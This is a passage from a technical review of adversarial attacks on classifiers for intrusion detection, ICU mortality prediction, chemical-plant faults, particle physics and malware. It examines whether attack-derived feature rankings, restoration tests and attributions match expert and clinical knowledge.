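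The age of the data affects the comparison with experts. Monitoring software has to read the contents of a connection to count root operations or detect whether a login succeeded. This was often possible in the 1990s, when remote logins were commonly unencrypted. Encryption now hides most of this content, so newer datasets usually describe a connection by the sizes, timing and directions of its packets. Three of the nine features in the table above, logged_in, is_guest_login and num_root, have no counterpart in such data, so an engineer working on a modern detector would need different expectations.

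The effects of attacks also differ between older and newer datasets. The review that summarises Wang's study describes an experiment in which Martins and colleagues attacked six denial-of-service classifiers. The average AUC fell by 13% on NSL-KDD and by 40% on the newer CICIDS2017. The review attributes the larger fall to attackers being able to modify a greater share of the features in CICIDS2017.

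Researchers still use older kinds of features. In *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage* (2026), a detector's most influential features include the number of bytes sent, the connection error rate and the share of connections to the same service. An engineer would recognise the last two as signs of a flooding attack.

### Rankings on newer traffic

In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021), McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues came closer than Marino and colleagues to stating an expectation in advance. They trained a classifier on the CICIDS2017 dataset to separate normal traffic from distributed denial of service, a flood of traffic sent by many machines. Before attacking the classifier, they compared the two kinds of traffic and identified the inter-arrival time, the gap between successive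 packets, as a likely sign of a flood. This expectation came partly from the dataset itself, so it was less independent than one from an outside engineer, but it could still have turned out wrong.

The classifier labelled all the unaltered traffic correctly. The fast gradient sign method reduced its accuracy to 58.57%, with a spread of about 15 percentage points between test sets. McCarthy and colleagues then repeatedly removed the feature that the attack had changed most and retrained the classifier. It's unclear why this attack would change some features more than others, unless the differences come from the limits on the scaled features or from gradients whose sign varies between records.

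In one experiment, they added features in dataset order. Accuracy under attack rose slightly when they added the total inter-arrival time of forward packets, which the client sends. They attribute this to the short gaps between packets in a flood, but the rise could be noise because results varied so much between test sets. They later ranked the features by importance and kept the top 20, which do not include this feature. The list does include four other inter-arrival features, in 6th, 9th, 15th and 16th place. CICIDS2017 has 14 such features out of about 80, so a random list of 20 would contain about 3.5 on average. A flag for network congestion ranks second, which an engineer would be unlikely to predict.

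Other studies of newer data use attribution, which cannot replace an attack ranking but shows which features experts would now have to judge. *Automated and Explainable Denial of Service Analysis for AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) identifies two critical indicators of a flood: the average length of the packets the server sends back and the minimum header length of the packets it receives. The first makes sense, because an overwhelmed server may send only short replies or none. The second is harder to interpret, because the two main transport protocols, TCP and UDP, have headers of different lengths, and the model may just have learned which protocol the floods in its training data used.

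The important features also vary between datasets, as *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows with SHAP. On CICIDS2017, the top feature measures how mixed the TCP flags in a connection are. On UNSW-NB15, the paper finds that the model relies on connection counts and on TTL, a number in each packet that limits how many more routers the packet can pass through. The starting TTL depends on the sender's operating system, so an engineer might suspect that the model had learned to recognise the laboratory machines that generated the hostile traffic. If the engineer had listed TTL in advance as a feature that should be irrelevant, its high ranking would have been a clear mismatch to investigate.

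Some recent work uses expert knowledge before the attack. *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings* (2022) groups 76 traffic features into categories to find which best suit generating adversarial examples. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, score each feature by how easily an attacker could alter it in real traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) limits its attacks to 42 features that the attacker controls, such as the number, size and timing of forward packets, and leaves the server's replies, TCP flags and protocol fields unchanged.

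This makes the attacks more realistic but limits what we can learn from their rankings. For example, a detector may rely most on the average length of the server's replies, and an engineer may have predicted this, but under these rules the attack can't change that feature, so it would tie for last in the attack ranking.

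## What did the rankings show outside network security?

Sun and colleagues ranked a medical classifier's features separately for each attack direction, and the two rankings had little in common. One agreed fairly well with clinical research on deaths in intensive care, while the other agreed with it no better than chance. In a simulated chemical plant, a ranking derived from attacks described the classifier accurately but identified the causes of faults only slightly better than chance.

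### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The medical records come from MIMIC-III, a database of patients treated in critical care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Each of the 37,559 records holds hourly values for 6 vital signs, such as heart rate, and 13 laboratory measurements, such as sodium. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

Sun and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to carry information across many time steps. Its AUC averaged 0.909 over five splits of the data. They balanced survivors and deaths in the training data but kept the original proportions in the test data. In testing, the network correctly predicted 81% of the deaths, and 41% of the patients it predicted would die did die.

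For more than half of the patients who the network correctly predicted would survive, the sparse attack changed the prediction to death by altering about 3% of the entries in a record (about 27 of 912), none by more than 0.15 of its feature's range. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder.

In the original units, the size of a 0.15 change depends on the measurement's range. Before rescaling, Sun and colleagues replaced every value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data, so the remaining range spans at most four interquartile ranges. If the middle half of sodium values lay between 136 and 142 mmol/L, for example, the range could be 24 mmol/L wide and the attack could change an entry by up to 3.6 mmol/L. A physician would probably notice a shift of that size if it appeared in several consecutive hours.

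### The ranking depends on the direction

The table lists the top six measurements in each attack direction, ranked by their susceptibility scores over the 48 hours. PaCO2 is the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood, and creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove.

| Rank | From "survives" to "dies" | Score | From "dies" to "survives" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
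| 2 | PaCO2 | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH | 0.54 |
| 6 | Albumin | 0.39 | Albumin | 0.54 |

Sodium's first place on the left means little, because the reported spread for each of the top five scores is between 0.12 and 0.15 and those features could easily swap places. On the right, creatinine and sodium score well above the rest.

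Lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, is 3rd in one direction and 16th of 19 in the other. Glucose goes from 4th to 16th, and diastolic blood pressure from last to 7th. Spearman's correlation between the two complete rankings is about 0.31, and two random rankings of 19 features would correlate at least that strongly about 10% of the time. The top-five lists share sodium, bicarbonate and creatinine, but an overlap of three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

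Reversing the attack on an unconstrained two-class linear model would not reorder the features, so lactate's two ranks suggest that it affects the network's prediction differently in different patients. The network may have learned a threshold like one used in clinical practice. *Cumulative lactate and hospital mortality in ICU patients* (van Beest, Brander and colleagues, 2013), for example, measured only how long and how far lactate stayed above 2.2 mmol/L, the upper limit of normal. With such a threshold, a small rise from a normal value would barely affect the prediction, whereas many patients the network predicts will die would have a high lactate that the attack could lower.

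Sun and colleagues do not discuss lactate's two ranks. They could test this explanation by comparing the starting lactate values of the two groups of patients and plotting the predicted risk as lactate rises.

### Comparison with clinical research

Sun and colleagues made the clinical interpretation themselves. They did not ask physicians to rank the measurements, and they judged the results mainly from two sample patients. The attack raised PaCO2 and lowered creatinine and sodium for the patient the network predicted would survive. It changed all three in the opposite direction for the patient the network predicted would die, which the researchers call "consistent with our intuition".

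Opposite attacks should change features in opposite directions whatever the model has learned, so the directions themselves are more informative. Rising PaCO2 can be a sign of failing lungs, so it makes sense that raising it would make death seem more likely. Lowering sodium fits too, because a study of elderly patients with sepsis, *The Relationship Between the Pan-Immune–Inflammation Value (PIV) and Mortality*, found that higher sodium went with lower mortality. It is surprising that lowering creatinine also made death seem more likely. That study and *Clinical characteristics and prognosis of patients with COVID-19 on mechanical ventilation* both linked high creatinine to death, so lowering it should have made the patient look healthier.

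Low creatinine can also reflect muscle loss during a long illness, so the network might have learned a real pattern. The patient may also have been unusual. The maps for the whole set of patients show only how large and how frequent the changes were, so they don't show whether the attack usually raised or lowered creatinine, the top feature in one of the two rankings.

In the sample patients, overestimating sodium about eight hours before the prediction pushed the network towards "survives", but doing so in the final hour pushed it towards "dies". The network may have been responding to a rise in sodium rather than to its level. A physician's expectation that low sodium is dangerous would match the earlier effect but not the later one.

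The rankings can also be compared with research on single measurements. In the elderly sepsis patients, pH best separated those who died from those who survived (AUC 0.731), followed by creatinine (0.703), albumin (0.665), sodium (0.622), platelets (0.618) and lactate (0.614). A clotting test had an AUC of 0.660 but has no counterpart in the MIMIC-III records. The confidence intervals are wide, so the order is uncertain.

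Five of these six measurements are in the top six for attacks that change the prediction from "dies" to "survives", but only three are in the top six for attacks in the other direction. Both top sixes contain only laboratory measurements, of which there are 13. Two random sets of six from those 13 would share 2.8 measurements on average. They would share at least five only 2.5% of the time, so the first match is better than chance, but the second is not, because they would share at least three 62% of the time.

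A list of danger signs would plausibly fit the first direction better, since an attack on patients the network predicts will die has to remove such signs. However, nobody fixed this list before the attack, and a different group of patients would lead to a different list. Among the ventilated COVID-19 patients, for instance, albumin had no detectable association with death.

Clinical research is also divided on lactate and pH. In *Lactate indices as predictors of in-hospital mortality or 90-day survival*, Hayashi, Endoh and colleagues (2020) studied 781 patients from MIMIC-III and found that the highest lactate value at 24 hours was a significant predictor of death in hospital. Lactate is therefore informative for at least some patients in the database, despite ranking 16th. But a third of the patients in this study died, three times the share in the LSTM's data.

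*Exploring dynamic change in arterial base excess with patient outcome* found no significant association between survival and either lactate at admission or peak lactate in the first six hours, in a group where 11.2% died. In *A retrospective study of multivariable analysis of predictive values of lactate-related ratios*, Dinç, Genç Moralar and colleagues (2025) report a higher average pH among the patients who died, although acidic blood is the usual warning sign. A physician writing down expectations for lactate and pH before an adversarial attack would therefore need to specify the kind of patient and the stage of illness.

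### How the data and the score affect the ranks

Some of the ranking comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They replaced extreme values, which in intensive care are often the alarming ones. If the middle half of creatinine values lay between 0.7 and 1.5 mg/dL, the rule would replace everything above 2.7, usually with the patient's previous value. The network could then receive almost normal creatinine values for a patient with severe kidney failure. Lactate is similarly skewed, so the same rule could remove many of the high values that clinical studies associate with death.

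Very different changes can also produce the same score, because the score multiplies the largest change by the share of patients changed. Creatinine's total of 1.95 averages about 0.04 per hour. An attack could reach that figure by changing creatinine by up to 0.1 in 41% of patients, or by up to 0.5 in 8% of patients. In the second case, one patient's value could change by 0.5 while the others changed very little. Sun and colleagues also calculated the average change for each measurement and hour, but did not publish a ranking based on it.

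Scores were higher overall in the direction from "dies" to "survives". A likely reason is that the attack needed larger or more frequent changes to succeed in this direction. The number of patients cannot explain the difference, because far more patients survived than died and maxima tend to grow with the number of records, which would favor higher scores in the opposite direction.

The attacks mostly change measurements from recent hours, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the way an LSTM remembers and forgets. The latest values may also be the best guide to a patient's condition. A third reason is that records shorter than 48 hours had filler added at the beginning to reach that length. The median record was 32 hours long, so at least half the records contained only filler in the first 16 hours. If the network ignores the filler, as intended, changing it does not help the attack, so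 no measurement can have a high frequency of change in those hours.

Not every measurement follows this pattern. When the attack changed the prediction from "survives" to "dies", the scores for PaCO2, albumin and glucose were highest at the final hour, while respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were more susceptible earlier. Adding up the scores over 48 hours favours measurements that the attack changes a little at many times. That may have helped sodium rank first, even though it was not among the highest-scoring measurements at the hour of prediction.

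### When to repeat a blood test

Sun and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use the scores to decide how often to repeat laboratory tests. A clinician would run the model at admission and then repeat the tests more often for measurements with high susceptibility. Laboratory tests are expensive, so this could save money without making the assessment less accurate.

Their experiments do not test this proposal, and the scores lack some of the information it would need. The value of repeating a test depends partly on how much the result is likely to have changed since the last one. Suppose a change of one standard deviation in sodium moves the predicted risk score by 2, and the same change in lactate moves it by 1. If sodium typically drifts by 0.1 standard deviations over six hours and lactate by 0.8, the score is expected to move by 0.2 for sodium and 0.8 for lactate, so lactate is the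 better test to repeat even though the model is half as sensitive to it.

Lactate ranked low when the attack changed the prediction from "survives" to "dies", so a clinician who followed the scores would rarely repeat the test in patients the model predicts will survive. If those patients start with normal lactate, a later rise could be one of the first signs that the model is wrong. The attack searches for the smallest change that would alter the model's prediction, which need not resemble how patients deteriorate.

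Sun and colleagues prepared the data in two ways that cause further problems. They filled hours without a measurement with the patient's average, so many of the hourly laboratory entries do not correspond to a blood sample. The attack can change one of these filled entries alone, but a wrong laboratory result would also change the average and every entry filled from it. They also aligned the records to their most recent hours and cut off the beginnings of long ones. A model trained on the end of a stay may behave differently at admission, when the clinician would first use it.

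Clinical studies of repeated measurements address the question more directly. *Course of lactate, pH and base excess for prediction of mortality* (Schork, Moll and colleagues, 2021) collected values from 4,067 patients at admission and about 24 hours later, plus the extremes from the first and second days. This design can show whether a later value predicts death better than the first. *Exploring dynamic change in arterial base excess with patient outcome* found no association between death and base excess (a measure of the blood's acid-base balance) at admission, but did find one when comparing base excess over the first 6 and 12 hours. Repeating a test can therefore be useful even when the first result is uninformative.

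Researchers could test the proposal on existing records by hiding some of the laboratory results. They would check whether a schedule based on susceptibility predicts deaths better than a fixed schedule with the same number of tests. Until someone does this, ordering fewer tests because of a low score would be risky.

### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

Documentation for industrial systems sometimes records the cause of each fault, so researchers can check a ranking without relying on opinion. Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023) did this in *ABIGX*, using 33 variables and 14 types of fault from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a benchmark. For example, the documented signs of a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling system appear in the reactor temperature, the cooling water flow and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor.

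Their method starts from a faulty state of the plant and uses projected gradient descent to find a nearby state that the neural network represents as normal. Each variable's contribution is the difference between its faulty and corrected values, multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line between the two states. For a linear classifier, the contribution is the change times the weight. The ranking therefore measures how much each change affected the output rather than how far the variable moved.

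Zhuo and colleagues scored the rankings by the probability that a documented root-cause variable received a higher contribution than another variable. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Agreement with root causes, plant classifier | Agreement with root causes, wafer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.557 | 0.839 |
| Gradient alone | 0.573 | 0.571 |
| Integrated gradients from a normal state | 0.415 | 0.814 |
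| DeepLift (another attribution method) | 0.400 | 0.812 |

On the plant, ABIGX was barely better than chance and slightly worse than the gradient alone. A version that used an ordinary attack on the network's output reached 0.608, the highest value for the plant classifier. ABIGX gave the root causes 7.5% of the total contribution. In the two faults illustrated in the paper, two or three of the 33 variables are root causes, so an even split would give them between 6% and 9%. On a separate model that detected faults without identifying their type, ABIGX scored 0.382, so root causes tended to rank below other variables.

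Yet the ranking described the classifier well. Zhuo and colleagues took a normal state and replaced its values with those from a faulty state, starting with the variables that ABIGX ranked highest. The network's confidence in the fault rose quickly, with an area under the curve of 0.890. When they removed the faulty values in the same order, confidence fell quickly, with an area of 0.032. The version with the ordinary attack matched the root causes better but did worse on both tests, at 0.726 and 0.135.

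The network was probably relying on the effects of the faults. Control systems respond to a disturbance by adjusting other parts of the plant, so the variables that change most may be far from the original fault. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) cites earlier work on the same plant, which found that variables with large deviations were often symptoms rather than causes. A classifier can use those symptoms to identify a fault correctly without representing what caused it.

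Zhuo and colleagues also identify a reason unrelated to the plant's physics. A classifier has to distinguish faults from each other as well as from normal operation, so it gives weight to variables that matter only for other faults. In their simplified linear model, each fault affects one variable. With 14 faults, the classifier puts 14/27 of its weight for a fault on the right variable and spreads the other 13/27 over the other faults' variables. They prove that ABIGX reduces this effect in the simplified model, but on the plant the gradient alone still agreed slightly better with the root causes than ABIGX did.

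The results were much better for silicon wafers, where a network classified defect patterns from images and the researchers marked the defective areas as the root cause. The cause was visible in the same pixels that the network used to recognise the pattern, so cause and symptom were largely the same. The success on wafers therefore does not show that the method can trace a fault through a plant.

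A less demanding standard may suit the plant better. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) groups faults by the part of the process they should directly affect, such as the reactor. Different explanation methods agreed on a disturbance in the reactor's cooling water temperature but differed somewhat on a change in feed composition. These methods do not use adversarial attacks, but an attack ranking could be checked against the same groups. If the ranking pointed to the reactor, that would count in its favor even if it missed the faulty valve.

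### Measuring changes against measurement error

*MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025), an attack used in particle physics, divides the change to each input by that input's measurement uncertainty, then squares and averages the results. A change of a given size therefore counts for less when the instrument is less precise. This measure would also suit medical records.

Researchers applied the attack to seven signals that the IceCube detector at the South Pole had recorded as likely tau neutrinos. With an assumed uncertainty of 10% in each recorded amplitude, the attack changed the classification of one signal. Changing the other six required uncertainties about ten times as large, which the experiment rules out. The inputs were images, and the researchers did not rank their features, but measuring the changes against the uncertainty let them judge whether measurement error could plausibly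 explain each classification.

The same approach works with named features. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that distinguished two kinds of particle collision from 12 features. They assumed an uncertainty of 2% for momenta and 0.1% for angles, and let each feature change by at most three times its uncertainty. The attack lowered the network's AUC from 0.842 to 0.815 but did not affect a simple rule based on thresholds. The researchers did not publish a feature ranking either.

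Sun and colleagues wanted to find entries where a recording or measurement error could change the prediction, but they measured changes as fractions of each feature's range. Suppose an attack changes sodium and creatinine by 0.10 of their ranges, and the typical laboratory error is 0.04 of the range for sodium and 0.02 for creatinine. The two changes are equal as fractions of the range, but the sodium change is 2.5 times the typical error and the creatinine change is 5 times. An accidental error of that size is much more likely for sodium, so sodium is the value to check first.

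## Did the most-changed features cause the wrong answer?

The most-changed feature may not contribute most to the wrong answer, because the effect of a change also depends on how much the model uses the feature. For a linear classifier, each change contributes its size multiplied by the feature's weight to the score. In the linear example with weights of 3, 2 and 0.5 and a score 6 above the boundary, the smallest perturbation lowers the score by 6 under every norm, but the features contribute different amounts.

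| Norm | Changes to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Contributions | Share from x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −2, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 100% |
| L2 | −1.36, −0.91, −0.23 | 4.08, 1.81, 0.11 | 68% |
| L-infinity | −1.09, −1.09, −1.09 | 3.27, 2.18, 0.55 | 55% |

Under L-infinity, the attack changes all three features by the same amount, but their contributions rank them x₁, x₂, x₃, the same order as their weights. Under L2, x₃ changes a sixth as much as x₁ but contributes only 1/36 as much, because the attack changes a low-weight feature less and each unit of that change has less effect. Contributions still depend on the norm, as the last column shows.

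A feature can also change a lot without contributing to the wrong answer. In the earlier example with a weighted distance, the attack moved an ignored feature 80% as far as the other one, but the ignored feature contributed nothing.

For a neural network, the average gradient along the straight line between the two inputs can replace the weight, as in Zhuo and colleagues' study of the chemical plant. Suppose the score falls steadily by 3 as x₁ falls by one unit and then stays level, and an attack lowers x₁ by two units. Multiplying those two units by the gradient at the original input gives a fall of 6, and using the gradient at the attacked input gives 0. The average gradient is 1.5, which gives the correct fall of 3. When several features change, the contributions calculated this way add up to the total change in the score.

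### Restoring the original values

A restoration test measures the effect of changing a feature by setting that feature back to its original value and running the model again. It needs no gradients, so it also works for random forests.

The classifier's answer alone is a poor measure of a feature's contribution. The smallest successful perturbation moves the score only just past the boundary, so undoing any change that helped the attack, however slight, restores the original answer. If an attack goes further than necessary, undoing even the most effective change may not restore it. The next table shows what happens in the linear example when an attack lowers every feature by the same amount.

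| Each feature lowered by | Score after the attack | Score with x₁ restored | Score with x₂ restored | Score with x₃ restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.05 | 3.25 | 2.15 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −5 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | −10.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −9 |

A positive score means that the original answer has returned. Judged by the answer, all three changes were necessary in the first row, only the change to x₁ was in the second, and none was in the third. The classifier is the same in each case. A better measure is the share of the lost score that returns:

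(score with the feature restored − score after the attack) / (original score − score after the attack).

This gives 55% for x₁, 36% for x₂ and 9% for x₃ in every row.

The calculation should use the model's raw score or, with several classes, the difference between the raw scores of the original and new answers. This is because probabilities near 0 and 1 barely move even when the score changes a lot. If we convert the scores in the last row to probabilities with the logistic function, restoring x₁ raises the probability of the original answer from almost 0 to 0.18, and restoring x₂ raises it only to 0.01. The effects of the three features then add up to about 19% of the lost probability, although no other features changed.

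Researchers can also test a whole attack ranking by restoring features from the top down and counting how many it takes to recover the original answer, much as Zhuo and colleagues removed faulty values. In the last row of the table, restoring x₁ and x₂ together gives a score of 4.5, so two features are enough. If a ranking needs about as many restorations as a random order, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

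### Allowing only some features to change

A restricted attack searches for a new perturbation that changes only features in a chosen subset. Suppose each feature in the linear example can move by at most 2.5. An attack on x₁ alone succeeds because it needs a change of 2. Attacks on x₂ alone and x₃ alone fail because they would need changes of 3 and 12. But an attack on x₂ and x₃ together succeeds by changing each by 2.4.

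So an attack can fool this classifier without changing x₁, even though restoring x₁ undid the attack that lowered every feature by 1.1. The restoration test shows that the change to x₁ was necessary in that adversarial example, but not that protecting x₁ from changes would make the classifier safe.

If an attack restricted to a subset of features succeeds, it proves that changing those features is enough to fool the model. A failed attack is weaker evidence that they are not enough, because the search may have missed a perturbation that exists, as ZOO did on XGBoost.

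### Changes that work only together

Testing features one at a time can mislead when the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose two invented detectors each use two yes-or-no features, which both start at 0. The first detector raises an alarm only if both features are 1, and the second raises one if at least one is. An attack switches both features to 1 and causes a false alarm in each detector.

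| Test | Alarm needs both features | Alarm needs either feature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lost score that returns when one feature is restored | 100% for each | 0% for each |
| Share of the full effect when only one feature changes | 0% for each | 100% for each |

When the detector gives the wrong answer only if both features change, restoring one feature at a time assigns each of them 100% of the credit, for a total of 200%. When either change is enough, restoration assigns them no credit, although everything else is the same. Changing one feature at a time produces the opposite pattern. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that neither feature mattered.

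Running both tests can show that features interact: if restoring a feature reverses the attack's whole effect but changing it alone does nothing, the change works only in combination with others. Averaging the two results gives each feature 50% in both detectors, which is also its Shapley value here. Calculating Shapley values for more features requires testing many more combinations (76 features have about 7.6 × 10²² subsets), so researchers have to sample combinations or test features in groups.

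### Attacking traffic features by group

*Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings* applies restricted attacks to intrusion detection. The researchers trained a neural network on 76 features of CICIDS2017 traffic to label connections as normal or as one of 14 types of network attack. They then used the fast gradient sign method with a mask that limited changes to one group of features or a combination of groups. They attacked all 2,777,668 connections that the network had classified correctly and counted any wrong label as a success, even when the network mistook one type of network attack for another.

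The fast gradient sign method uses a single gradient, so the change to one feature does not depend on whether the others may change. The masked record is therefore the same as the full adversarial example with every feature outside the group restored to its original value. With an attack that takes many steps, the two would differ, because each step depends on the changes made in earlier steps.

| Features the attack could change | Number of features | Success at a budget of 0.001 | At 0.01 | At 0.1 |
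|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 9.05% | 38.22% | 59.99% |
| Forward packets (from the client) | 24 | 5.78% | 17.35% | 50.27% |
| Packet payload (mostly lengths) | 16 | 1.82% | 12.55% | 27.35% |
| Backward packets (from the server) | 22 | 2.55% | 11.80% | 17.35% |
| Timing | 27 | 3.21% | 10.81% | 19.09% |
| Connection as a whole | 15 | 1.94% | 7.58% | 18.07% |
| Packet headers (mostly flags) | 14 | 0.05% | 0.46% | 6.98% |

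Forward-packet features ranked first among the single groups at every budget. At a budget of 0.001, timing features were second and payload features fifth, but payload features rose to second at 0.01. Testing only one budget would therefore have produced an order that doesn't hold at other budgets.

The groups differ in size, and the attack changes every permitted feature by the same amount, so a larger group receives a larger total change. Group size explains little of the header features' poor result, although the paper suggests that they did worst partly because their group is the smallest. The group of features describing the connection as a whole has only one more feature, yet it was over 16 times as successful at a budget of 0.01. The paper's other suggestion, that packet flags have little effect on the classification, is more convincing. Random groups of the same size would be a good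 baseline for the remaining comparisons.

The groups also overlap. Ten of the 16 payload features are in the forward or backward group too, so the success rates of these groups are not independent evidence, and the overall success cannot be divided between the groups.

The overall percentages combine attacks on hostile and normal traffic, and 81% of the attacked connections were normal. The paper's counts let us separate the two. At a budget of 0.01, attacks on hostile traffic succeeded 71% of the time with forward features, 55% with backward features and 53% with payload features. On normal traffic, the rates were 4.6%, 1.4% and 2.8%. Payload features therefore rank second overall because of the normal connections.

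For some types of network attack, the order differs even more. On port scans, in which an intruder tries many ports to see which ones respond, changing backward features succeeded 89.49% of the time at a budget of 0.01, and changing forward features succeeded 59.59% of the time. At a budget of 0.001, the rates were 19.78% and 10.15%. A network engineer might have predicted this, because most of the ports that a scan tries are closed and the server's replies are short or missing. These results support the researchers' conclusion that no choice of groups is best for every type of network attack.

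Letting the attack change more features did not always make it more successful. DoS Slowhttp is a denial-of-service attack that ties up a web server with very slow requests. At a budget of 0.01, the network mislabelled 8.5% of these connections when only forward features changed, 8.7% when only backward features changed and 69.7% when both did. A linear model could show the same jump if each group's changes moved the score halfway to the boundary, so the jump does not prove that the groups interact. But when all 76 features changed, the rate fell to 25.5%. This drop could not happen in a linear classifier with two classes, because each extra feature would move the score further in the same direction.

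A likely reason is that the attack relies on the gradient at the original record. Once many features have moved, some of the other changes may push the score the wrong way. The researchers found a similar case in CIC-DDoS2019, a newer dataset of distributed floods. For floods that use TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol, changing only the forward features succeeded 5.80% of the time, compared with 1.69% for changing all features. An attack ranking would rank these counterproductive changes as high as the helpful ones, because they are equally large.

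### Changes that work against the attack

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, tried to count such changes using attributions. They attacked eight models trained on three datasets:

- CuckooTrace, with 1,549 yes-or-no features that describe what 40,000 Windows programs did when they ran in an isolated environment,
- EMBER, with 2,351 features extracted from program files without running them, and
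- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

On the two malware datasets, the attacks altered features of the malware step by step until the model labelled it harmless. On the digits, they added random noise to the background. Amich and Eshete then computed attributions for each attacked input, using LIME for the programs and SHAP for the digits, and checked the sign of the attribution for every feature the attack had changed. A positive attribution for the wrong label means the feature's new value supports that label.

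For a model with two classes, precision here is the share of changed features that support the wrong answer. With ten classes, as for the digits, it is averaged over the nine wrong labels. A sample counts as highly correlated with its perturbation if its precision is above 0.5. On average, 45% of the adversarial samples for each model did not meet this threshold, and 36% of the changes supported the correct answer.

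They also ran an attack that could change only the features that supported the correct answer, according to attributions computed for the unaltered inputs.

| Data | Model | Samples with low correlation | Changes supporting the correct answer | Accuracy after the original attack | Accuracy after the restricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Neural network | 65% | 33% | 6% | 0% |
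| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 65% | 39% | 22% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 64% | 61% | 19% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Single decision tree | 33% | 38% | 8% | 1% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees (similar to a random forest) | 67% | 55% | 16% | 0% |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 5% | 7% | 56% | 27% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 3% | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| MNIST | Neural network | 56% | 49% | 33% | 25% |

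The average of 45% is not typical of any of these models. On EMBER, almost all the samples were highly correlated with their perturbations, while for four of the five models on CuckooTrace, only about a third were. Amich and Eshete's formula divides by all the attacked samples, including those that failed to fool the model. But the boosted trees were still 56% accurate after the attack, so the reported 95% of highly correlated samples makes sense only if Amich and Eshete left the failures out.

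"Low correlation" is also easy to misread, because the measure counts changes regardless of their size or effect. Suppose an attack on the linear example lowers x₁ by 3 and raises x₂ and x₃ by 0.5 each. The score falls from 6 to −1.75, entirely because of x₁. Only one change in three helped the attack, so the sample would have a low correlation with its perturbation even though the cause of the wrong answer is obvious. Changes with an attribution of zero also lower the precision. For the neural network on CuckooTrace, only a third of the changes supported the correct answer, yet two thirds of the samples had low correlation, which suggests that many changes had no effect.

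The results also do not apply to every kind of attack. Random noise in the background of a digit will include useless changes, because the pixels are not chosen for their effect. The smallest L2 perturbation that fools a linear classifier contains no change that works against the attack. Amich and Eshete say they chose their attacks for convenience and effectiveness, so the counts partly reflect how simple those attacks were.

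The attributions come closer to a restoration test on CuckooTrace than on EMBER. The paper describes LIME as setting random features to zero and fitting a linear model to the resulting outputs. The attacks on CuckooTrace only switched features from 0 to 1, so setting a changed feature to zero restores it. Its attribution therefore approximates the average effect of restoring it while other features are also set to zero at random. On EMBER, the original value is often not zero (a file's size, for example, never is), so setting a changed feature to zero often doesn't restore it.

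Even on CuckooTrace, LIME only estimates the effect. Amich and Eshete warn that its linear approximation may be inaccurate for complex models such as random forests, and that its results can vary between runs. They mention these limits partly because some attacks failed even though most of the changes they made seemed to help. Those attacks could also have failed with LIME's estimates being correct, if the helpful changes had small effects and a few harmful ones had large effects.

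The restricted attack provides better evidence because it measures the models' answers directly. Limiting the attack to fewer features lowered accuracy by a further 13 percentage points on average, so the original attacks must have changed many features that did not help. The further drop was largest for the boosted trees, even though their attributions had shown few unhelpful changes. Counting the signs of attributions is therefore a poor way to predict how much an attack could improve.

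### Masking instead of restoring

Anyone who has only the attacked input, such as a detector's operator, cannot restore the original values. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, instead replaced features with a neutral value. They computed attributions for images with integrated gradients, which averages gradients as described at the start of this section but starts from a dark image rather than the original input. They then darkened the pixels with the highest attributions and checked whether the label changed.

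On handwritten digits, masking the top 20% of attributions changed the label of 19% of the unaltered images. It changed the label of 72% of the images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, 68% with projected gradient descent, 67% with DeepFool and 53% with the Carlini and Wagner attack. On photographs, masking the top 0.4% changed the label of a third of the unaltered images and between 71% and 97% of the attacked ones. The researchers conclude that a small set of features with high attributions causes an adversarial example's wrong answer.

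Another possible explanation is that many adversarial examples lie close to the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can change their label. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner, the two attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation, produced the most fragile photographs, with 95% and 97% changing label. But they produced the least fragile digit images, so closeness to the boundary cannot be the whole explanation. Masking the same number of random pixels would show how much of the effect depends on the attributions.

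The evidence that a few pixels cause the wrong answer is stronger for adversarial patches, which cover part of a photograph with a conspicuous image. When Jha and colleagues added a patch showing a banana, a toaster or a baseball, masking the 0.4% of pixels with the highest attributions changed the label of at least 98% of the successfully attacked photographs. Most of the masked pixels were inside the patch, so the attributions had found the part of the photograph that the attack changed. But masking may not restore the original label, and darkening a pixel can also remove genuine evidence. Masking therefore shows that the label depends on these pixels, but not that changing them caused the error.

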